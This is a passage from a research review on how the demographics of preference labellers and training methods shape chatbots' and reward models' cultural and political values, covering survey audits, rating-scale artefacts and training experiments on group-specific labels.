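People with the same opinion can use a rating scale differently. Some avoid the ends of the scale, while others mostly use them. Suppose ten people prefer answer A to answer B and rate them 55 and 45, while one person prefers B and rates them 0 and 100. Both answers get the same average, even though ten of the eleven people prefer A. If people in one country used the extremes more often, their preferences would have more influence on the average.

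Comparing answers avoids this problem because it counts only which answer each person rated higher, but it discards how strongly people feel. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings. In their third case study, they measured satisfaction both by average rating and by how often people chose a model.

Safety ratings often have no second answer to compare, so researchers need another method. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used a collection of AI-generated images that people had rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). For each score, they calculated how often a reference group considered the images harmful:

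precision(s) = P(reference says harmful | labeller gave score s)

If this rises with every step from 0 to 4, higher scores consistently indicate greater harm as the reference group sees it. If it is instead 30% for scores of 1, 2 and 3 and jumps to 80% at 4, the labeller separates the worst images from the rest, but differences between the lower three scores don't show which images the reference group would consider worse. A second measure checks how well labellers separate harmful images from harmless ones overall.

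When trained experts were the reference, Latino and East Asian labellers had the weakest step-by-step relationship but separated harmful from harmless images about as well as other groups, a pattern that a simple average would have missed. Black labellers had the weakest results on both measures only when the other labellers were the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did. A low result therefore shows that a group differs from the reference, not that it rates badly. The method cannot explain why a group differs, so the researchers recommend asking people about their reasons. The study compared ethnic groups, and its methods have not yet shown how much of the difference between countries comes from how people use the rating scale.

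Relying on English text can make countries seem more or less different than they are. CREHate, D3CODE and "Whose Norms?" all used English text, and PRISM mostly did. When Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed, the most common reason they identified was sarcasm, which is easy to miss in an unfamiliar variety of English. A labeller who misses a sarcastic insult will seem more tolerant than they are. But people in Brazil or Egypt who are fluent in English are probably more exposed to American and British culture than their neighbours are, so English-only studies may underestimate the differences between countries.

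D3CODE let people say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. It seems unlikely that people in the mostly English-speaking regions understood less. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, while others guessed. The researchers removed these responses from their analysis, but any guesses remained and were counted as opinions.

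Instructions cause similar problems, since "offensive" and "harmful" can mean different things to different people. Lee and colleagues had labellers first read a definition of hate speech and some examples. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive" and let the other half use their own, which makes it possible to test how much the wording matters. They also included five comments they considered plainly harmless as checks, and removed anyone who failed even one.

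Such checks catch inattentive people, but they can also exclude someone with an unusual but sincere opinion. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating, and they acknowledge that separating honest disagreement from error needs more work. A fairly simple improvement would be to show people some of the same items again a few weeks later. Most sincere opinions should stay the same, while careless answers and guesses would change more often.

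## Whose values do finished chatbots and reward models express?

Researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions that pollsters ask people, then check whose answers are closest to the chatbot's. Such audits have mostly found that chatbots' answers lean Western, although recent models describe other countries' values fairly well when the prompt names the country. The method has serious weaknesses, and it cannot show by itself whether labellers caused a lean.

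### How a survey audit works

An audit compares the percentage of people in a group who chose each answer to a question with the model's percentages for the same answers. Researchers can get the model's percentages by reading the probability it gives each option, asking the question many times and counting the answers, or asking the model to state the percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, chose the last method because earlier work had found it the most accurate.

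For questions whose options run in order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a common score is:

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. Moving everyone by one option gives a distance of 1. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and researchers average the score over all the questions.

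Suppose a survey asks whether adult children have a duty to look after their parents. The percentages here are invented.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | |
| Country A | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0.78 |
| Country B | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0.93 |

The easiest way to find W is to compare running totals. The model's are 10, 50 and 90, while country A's are 40, 80 and 95. The differences of 30, 30 and 5 points add up to 65, so W is 0.65. Dividing W by 3 gives 0.22, and subtracting that from 1 gives a match of 0.78. The same steps give 0.93 for country B, so the model's answers are closer to B's.

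A model that gave every option 25% would also score 0.78 with country A and 0.90 with country B. A high score may therefore mean very little, and differences between groups are usually more informative than the scores themselves.

The answers to some questions, such as which of several problems is the most important, have no natural order. For these questions, Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the percentages option by option and ignores how far apart the options are.

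### From American polls to the World Values Survey

Two collections of survey questions set the pattern for this research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which draws on 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center and covers 60 groups of Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Researchers still use both collections, but the models tested in the original studies are obsolete. Early audits generally found that models' answers resembled those of people in the United States, other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

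Liu and colleagues compared the answers of models up to GPT-5 with those from 66 countries on 144 questions. GPT-5 had the highest average match, 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States and Chile best, at about 0.90 and 0.89, and Egypt and Myanmar worst, at about 0.79. It did not match China especially well, and its pattern across countries was similar to GPT-4's.

A country whose opinions are near the world average will score well with any model that gives middling answers. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how closely each country matched the average of all the human answers. Compared with this baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as expected and closer than expected to some other rich countries. It was further than expected from most countries, including Chile, despite Chile's high score.

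*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* reports a more recent test, using GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers asked each model to estimate a population's survey answers, then placed the estimates on the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared them with the real positions of 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the real positions. Always choosing the centre of the map would have given a smaller average error of 0.40 units. Naming the country reduced the models' error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

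Four of the five countries with the largest remaining errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The average error was 0.40 for Thailand and 0.09 for Iran. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression values. The models' estimates were also somewhat out of date, best fitting surveys taken between 4.5 and 7 years before each country's latest one.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together near the middle of most cultural dimensions. The newer models seem to do better, mostly keeping countries as far apart as the surveys do, although Claude and Qwen still bunched them together on some axes. However, asking a model to estimate a country's answers mainly tests its knowledge, not the advice it gives.

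### Does the chatbot adapt to language or country?

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much prompt wording matters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 language-country combinations. The table shows how far each change to the prompt moved the answers towards those of real people, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

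| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 came much closer to the answers people in a country give when it was asked to predict them than when a user only mentioned being from there, so it evidently had information about the country that it didn't use in its own answers. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a Moroccan who asks for an opinion may not want the average Moroccan's. The predictions were best on religion and much worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated how much people in India trust them and failed to predict the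 unusually high trust that people in China report.

Studies disagree on whether asking in a country's own language improves a model's match with that country. Liu and colleagues found that it did in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For example, asking in Chinese raised the models' average match with China from 0.81 to 0.84. Wedgwood and colleagues found that language alone made little difference or made the match worse. The methods may explain the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues asked for percentages while Wedgwood and colleagues made the models pick one option, which cannot reflect a divided population.

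### Noticing a taboo in an ordinary request

A chatbot whose answers match a country's survey responses can still be tactless there. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots notice a cultural problem that the user hasn't pointed out. In one set of scenarios, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw bread away, which people there consider disrespectful. The chatbot passes if it explicitly recognises the problem.

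The test has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, written by language models in the local language and selected by two native speakers per country. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, leaving irrelevant ones out of the score. Its grades matched people's in about 88% of a sample. The table gives, for some of the models, the percentage of scenarios in which each detected the problem.

| Model | United States | South Korea | India | Türkiye | Average of ten countries |
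|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 89 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 | 88 | 58 | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 75 | 63 | 52 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84 | 73 | 41 | 44 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Ten leading models recognised 83.2% of the problems when they appeared in a short, direct request with little else, but only 49.9% when they were part of a larger task. Much of the failure therefore comes from models not applying knowledge they have. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models developed for particular countries, and most scored below 15%, so training on the local language is not enough.

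The differences between countries are harder to interpret because the test uses only one language per country. With English prompts, scores rose for the non-European languages and fell for the European ones, so India's low score may partly reflect the models' weaker Hindi. The scoring also favours explicit warnings. A chatbot that replaced red ink with blue on Korean name tags, where red is taboo, without commenting on the change would probably get no credit, although many users might prefer that to a warning.

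### How stable are the answers?

Survey audits assume that a model's answers reflect something fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this by asking five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changing only the format. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

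Forced choices can create apparent preferences too. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when every answer favoured one country over another, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Forced choices may still help predict what a chatbot will advise when it has to take a side, but they are weak evidence of preferences it would express on its own.

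Another problem is that a model may favour one end of a scale whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire containing opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Unlike people, models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. More capable models showed less of it, but still more than the average person.

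Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values, but the same bias could affect cultural surveys. The World Values Survey asks people to rate abortion and homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A model that favoured high numbers regardless of the question would seem tolerant of both.

Models may also recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models answered less consistently when questionnaire items were rewritten to make their purpose less obvious. The effect was clear for personality but weaker for values. Training models to follow instructions also made their scores depend more on the value an item openly targets, so this training may change a model's questionnaire answers more than its advice.

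Comparisons between models seem more reliable than individual scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The models' ranking stayed fairly similar across topics and roles, and between English and Russian for the 11 models tested in both, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. However, the option that counted towards a higher score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify, and they never swapped the options in the main test. A model that tended to pick the second option would have scored high every time, which would make the ranking look stable regardless of the model's values. The study also has no human answers, so it cannot show whose values a model shares.

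Asking models for percentages may give steadier results. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* cites correlations above 0.96 between the percentages that models gave for original and altered prompts. But these percentages may reflect a model's predictions about people in general rather than the position it would take with a user.

### Why do reward models seem to favour less-educated Southerners?

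In Elle's audit of seven reward models, scores on OpinionQA best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high for agreement with the models, while people with extreme political views ranked low. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

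This seems to contradict the liberal, educated, Western lean that researchers usually report for chatbots. OpinionQA includes only Americans, so the audit could not have detected a Western lean, which explains part of the contradiction. The reward models' rankings of education groups were also much less similar to one another (a correlation of 0.42) than their rankings of income groups (0.91). Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the seven results are not independent.

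The measure may explain some of the rest. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, Elle's method turns them into nearly equal percentages. Such a model will match a divided group better than a united one, even if its scores favour no particular view. Less-educated Southerners may be more divided than other groups, and the low ranking of people with extreme views would fit this explanation. A simple check would be to compare each group with a model that always gives equal percentages.

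Survey questions may also be a poor way to test reward models. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, avoided multiple-choice questions when testing a reward model because the answers are so short. Elle used only one question format in the main tests, and most of the reward models date from 2023. The evidence that the models had similar biases is therefore stronger than the evidence about whom they favoured.

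Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by describing the group in the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member, or adding a question and answer about a person's identity. Most models matched the target group better without these additions, and Elle found no evidence that prompting removes the bias.

### What changes during training?

Comparing a model before and after tuning gives better evidence of where its lean comes from. Ryan and colleagues did this with four chatbots built on two small base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They also tested any available versions that had gone through SFT but not preference optimisation.

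Tuning brought unplanned gains in reading comprehension, which improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly, although the chatbots were mainly meant for English. Tülu 2 improved in all nine, probably because about 13% of its SFT data was in languages other than English. Results were mixed when models had to extract an answer from a passage. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six languages, and all four chatbots got worse in Bengali.

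Tuning also widened the gap between varieties of English. The models read conversations from a word-guessing game and had to work out the secret word. Base Mistral guessed it about 8% of the time, whether the speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian. SFT raised accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans. Their lead over Indian speakers grew from about 1 percentage point to between 15 and 17, depending on the version. Preference optimisation had much less effect.

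To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to those of Americans than to those of people in three other countries. A negative number means they were closer to the other country's.

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
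| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots moved in similar directions, while their agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States. American labellers' preferences cannot directly explain all of these shifts, because only the Llama 2 chatbot learned from human preferences. The other three learned from GPT-4's preferences, although GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback. Meta had not released the SFT version of Llama 2, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of its example answers from that of its preference labels.

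Chatbots don't always adopt the preferences of the reward model used to train them. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the Starling reward model to score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions, though it ranked Morocco highest overall. The chatbot trained with this reward model kept preferences close to those of base Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that tuning doesn't change such preferences when similar questions do not come up in training.

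An audit of a finished chatbot measures only the combined effect of its original training text, example answers, preference labels and any instructions the developer adds. To isolate the labellers' influence, researchers have to train copies of the same model on labels from different people, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

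## Does changing the labellers change the chatbot?

Copies of one model turn out differently when they are trained on different people's judgements. In the most detailed experiment with live ratings, the differences were small. They are larger when researchers replace a group's mixed opinions with its most common answer. How developers combine labels can matter as much as whose labels they use.

### Training on one group at a time

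In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical gender bias. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave 27,375 ratings in total, 5,475 for each quality.

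The prompts all concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The 1,761 answers came from a small open model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so participants saw a wide range of attitudes. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different scores to 85% of the answers.

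The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups, after the researchers allowed for people's other characteristics. The last column converts the odds into the probability of a high rating, for an answer that the comparison group has a 50% chance of rating highly.

| Quality | Groups compared | Odds of a higher rating | Chance instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 18% lower | 45% |
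| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 21% lower | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 27% higher | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | 44% higher | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 28% higher | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | 58% higher | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | 41% lower | 37% |

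Expressing these differences as odds makes them look larger than they are. The 44% higher odds for emotional awareness amount to nine percentage points in this example. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, so gender, politics and ethnicity each predicted some ratings better than country did. But comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of national differences.

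Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven open models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They used DPO, with the higher-rated answer in each preference pair as the chosen one, and the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained copies' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

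Averaged over the seven models, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. The choice of labellers made no significant difference to the quality a copy was not trained on. For example, copies trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar emotional awareness.

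### How large is a difference of 0.05?

Each answer scored either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred passed. The toxicity difference is 3.5% of the full scale. Few users would notice either difference in a single conversation.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, less than twice the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings. Whose ratings a developer uses may therefore matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity, although the copies trained on one group had fewer ratings to learn from.

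The direction of the differences makes sense if some groups were more lenient raters. Men called fewer answers toxic, so training on their ratings discouraged toxic language less. Black and conservative participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, and the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness.

But those lower scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to those of White or liberal participants. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but this is little evidence that Black or conservative users would agree. Asking people from each group to rate the finished models would have been more informative. A group might well prefer the model trained on its own ratings, even if an outside judge scores that model lower.

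Some of the differences may also come from the particular people who took part. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group. Most of the Black participants were probably American, while the White participants came from both countries. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their similar results don't show that another 138 people would have had the same effect. Researchers could check this by splitting the participants at random, training a model on each half, and comparing the two models. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

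Survey answers seem to produce larger differences than live ratings. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), researchers used DPO to train four base models on one group's survey answers at a time. When the prompt didn't mention a group, the models chose their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.0% for models trained on another group's answers. Every group's match with its model improved, but the gaps between groups widened, even though each group had the same amount of training data.

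### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept the participants the same and varied how they treated the ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in models trained on the five-point toxicity ratings, by 0.225 with a three-point scale and by 0.198 with a binary one. The difference between the five-point and binary scales, 0.044, is slightly larger than the difference between women's and men's ratings.

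Comparing these scales doesn't prove that people give better labels on a five-point scale, because the researchers created the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, not by asking people again. They also left neutral ratings out of the binary version, so the models trained on it had fewer labels as well as less detailed ones.

The amount of data matters even more in the next experiment, which compared five ways of handling disagreement. The figures in the second column are estimated from the study's totals.

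| Treatment of the ratings | Labels to learn from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more views makes models safer. But requiring consensus left only about a twentieth as many labels as the full set, which could explain most of its poor result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have trained a model on 260 randomly chosen labels.

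Averaging probably worked so much better than majority voting because each answer had few raters. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since both methods leave one label per answer. If three people rated an answer 2, 3 and 4, no rating had a majority, so the study picked one at random. It did the same when an answer had only two raters and they disagreed. Majority voting was therefore often close to using one person's rating, and its results were similar to that method's. With 20 or 30 raters per answer, majority voting might do much better.

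Averaging the ratings achieved about 95% of the reduction in toxicity that keeping every rating did, which also weakens the case that disagreement itself is valuable. Averaging removes all trace of disagreement. If one person rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had rated it 3. It is safer to conclude that developers should use all the ratings they collect. Whether they should also preserve the disagreement depends on their goals, and a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a model represents minority views.

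The last experiment compared DPO with GRPO, using ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while the corresponding improvements with GRPO were only 0.020 and 0.029. The comparison may understate GRPO's effectiveness, because GRPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, and the participants had not rated those answers. DPO on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, more than DPO on both sets of ratings did. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than training on ratings of emotional awareness did. The models probably learned much the same thing from both sets of ratings, which was to stop being abusive.

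A commercial chatbot is rarely abusive, so training it on the same ratings would correct less. Changing the labellers might affect subtler behaviour, such as whether its advice favours the individual or the family, but an experiment on hostile prompts about gender cannot test that.

### When one group supplies 60% of the labels

Real training data mixes the opinions of several groups, usually in unequal amounts. The researcher who led the audit of 66 countries' opinions has since tested how such mixtures affect a model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American polls, to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. It includes only questions on which the two groups' most common answers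 fell on opposite sides of the scale.

For each comparison, the researchers built eleven training sets. The share of labels taken from the first group's majority answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and the rest came from the second group's. They trained three base models in five ways: with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The mixture varied only in the final stage, and earlier stages used equal shares from both groups.

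Half of the questions appeared in the training data, each in 25 different wordings. The researchers call these "covered" and tested the models on them in their original wording. They also tested the models on the other half, the "uncovered" questions. They measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. An even split scores 0.5. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training data, p:

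amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on data in which 60% of the labels were Democratic. This means it gave the Democratic answer to 72% of the covered questions on which it gave either party's answer. Its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The effect was much stronger when college graduates supplied 70% of the labels in a final round of DPO, after which the same model gave their answer 97% of the time.

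The next table shows the amplification scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. A negative score means the model's lean was smaller than the imbalance in its training data.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | −10 |
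| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 | −9 |

Part of the amplification on covered questions comes from how models choose an answer. Suppose 15 of a question's 25 wordings have the Democratic answer and 10 have the Republican one. A model could learn this perfectly and give the Democratic answer a probability of 60%. But if it always picks the most probable answer, it will choose the Democratic one every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of the top answer, amplification fell on every path, and fell most for SFT.

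The imbalance did not disappear, however, so the training itself also exaggerates it. DPO can turn a modest majority in the labels into near-certainty. With GRPO, learning slows once a model's answers are nearly all the same, because there is little left to compare.

On questions the labels did not cover, the models' answers still leaned towards the views of the group with more labels, but less strongly. The lean grew mainly as that group's share of the labels rose from 50% to 70%, then levelled off. Labels on one set of issues can therefore affect a model's answers on others.

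Reasoning before answering reduced the amplification. The researchers trained the models on examples that included a short argument for the given answer, so the models learned to write an argument first. Their agreement scores then roughly matched each group's share of the labels, with a 70% share producing about 70% agreement. A plausible explanation is that the argument's opening words commit the model to one side before it compares the final options. The opening words can favour different groups on different questions, whereas a model that answers directly picks the more common label each time. After reasoning, the models were almost fully confident in their answers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

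Adding general-knowledge questions to the training data did not stop the amplification, even when they outnumbered the opinion questions five to one. The order of the answer options mattered much more. When the researchers reversed it, the effect usually reversed too, and more Democratic labels in training led to more Republican answers. This suggests that the models had partly learned to pick an option number rather than an opinion. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate an imbalance in labels, but weaker evidence about the advice a chatbot would give in its own words.

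The labels also differ from a real workforce's because they are survey majorities, not people's judgements of chatbot answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question. If 60% of labellers were Democrats and 40% Republicans, 51% of their labels would say yes. In this experiment, 60% would, because each label follows its party's majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two parties' answers were often similar even where their majorities differed. An uneven mix of real labellers would therefore usually produce a smaller imbalance in the labels than the study's mixtures suggest.

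### Undoing a learned lean

A developer who discovers that a model has a political lean might try training it further on balanced data. To test this, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to produce 33 models, eleven from each of three base models. These ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained the models again on new mixtures of data.

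A second round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could bring all 33 models to an even split, and the mixture of new data needed was always between 40% and 60% Democratic. SFT trains a model towards whatever mixture is in the new data, so the earlier lean mattered little.

DPO on balanced data left most of the lean in place. DPO adjusts the model relative to its starting point, so preference pairs split evenly between the parties push it equally in opposite directions, and it stays roughly where it was. Removing a strong Republican lean required data with a clear majority of Democratic choices.

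Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, 17 of the 33 models could not reach an even split with any mixture in the final stage. When GRPO came before DPO, ten could not. GRPO probably fails here because a strongly Republican model may give the Republican answer in all eight attempts, which leaves no Democratic answer to reinforce.

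The path from SFT through DPO to GRPO also had the least amplification, but this doesn't show that it is the fairest. Its final stage started from a balanced model in that test, and a method that changes little will also leave an existing bias in place. A developer therefore needs to check for a lean before the final stage as well as after it.

Reversing a model's political lean does not necessarily erase the original one. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that later training had switched from favouring one party to favouring the other, and removed half of the change made in the final stage. In models trained in two stages, about half of the answers went back to the original party. The same removal changed almost none of the answers from models that later training had kept on the same side.

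### Passing a lean to another model

Developers often use one model's answers to train another, so a lean can spread beyond the model that learned it from labels. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups. These "teachers" answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller "student" models on the answers, with no questions about opinions.

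On the covered opinion questions, the agreement scores of opposing teachers differed by 62.8 percentage points on average. Their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model, and always in the same direction as the teachers' scores. So the students picked up between 2% and 9% of the difference. Some of this effect may come from habits of choosing particular option numbers, which varied widely between teachers on the common-sense questions. Such habits are a less likely explanation for the mathematics problems, which were not multiple choice.

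The effect is small, at a few percentage points, but it would be hard to trace. Someone checking the students' training data for political or religious opinions would have found only puzzles, facts and sums.

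## How much do the labels count against earlier training?

Preference labels usually change a chatbot's stance on contested questions less than the example answers it learned to imitate beforehand, and some of its leanings come from the original training text. Labels have less effect largely because the two answers in most preference pairs express nearly the same values. When researchers build pairs whose answers clearly disagree, labels can change a model's stance substantially, though how much depends on the training method and the starting model.

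### Stances form early

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and religion. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 92%. Their main measure is drift:

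drift = P(stance at the end of a training stage) − P(stance at its start)

The researchers began with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each model with SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

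The models learned the stances in their examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could easily give a model a stance on immigration without intending to.

In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions, so the new models had partly learned ChatGPT's tendency to decline to take sides. That tendency may have come from OpenAI's preference training, in which case earlier labellers influenced these models through the SFT data.

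Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on about 61,000 preference pairs from one of two standard collections. HH-RLHF contains the choices of Anthropic's 2022 labellers, and UltraFeedback contains answers that a language model rated. The team compared DPO with two other training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is a relative of DPO that does not compare the model being trained with the starting model.

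Most stances changed little, but the researchers' description of the drift as "minimal" understates the change on some topics. With UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, but by 1 under DPO. On abortion, support rose by 5 to 11 points.

### Why most pairs teach little about values

To measure the value gap in a preference pair, Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the stance of both answers, then calculated the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

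value gap = √[(s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²]

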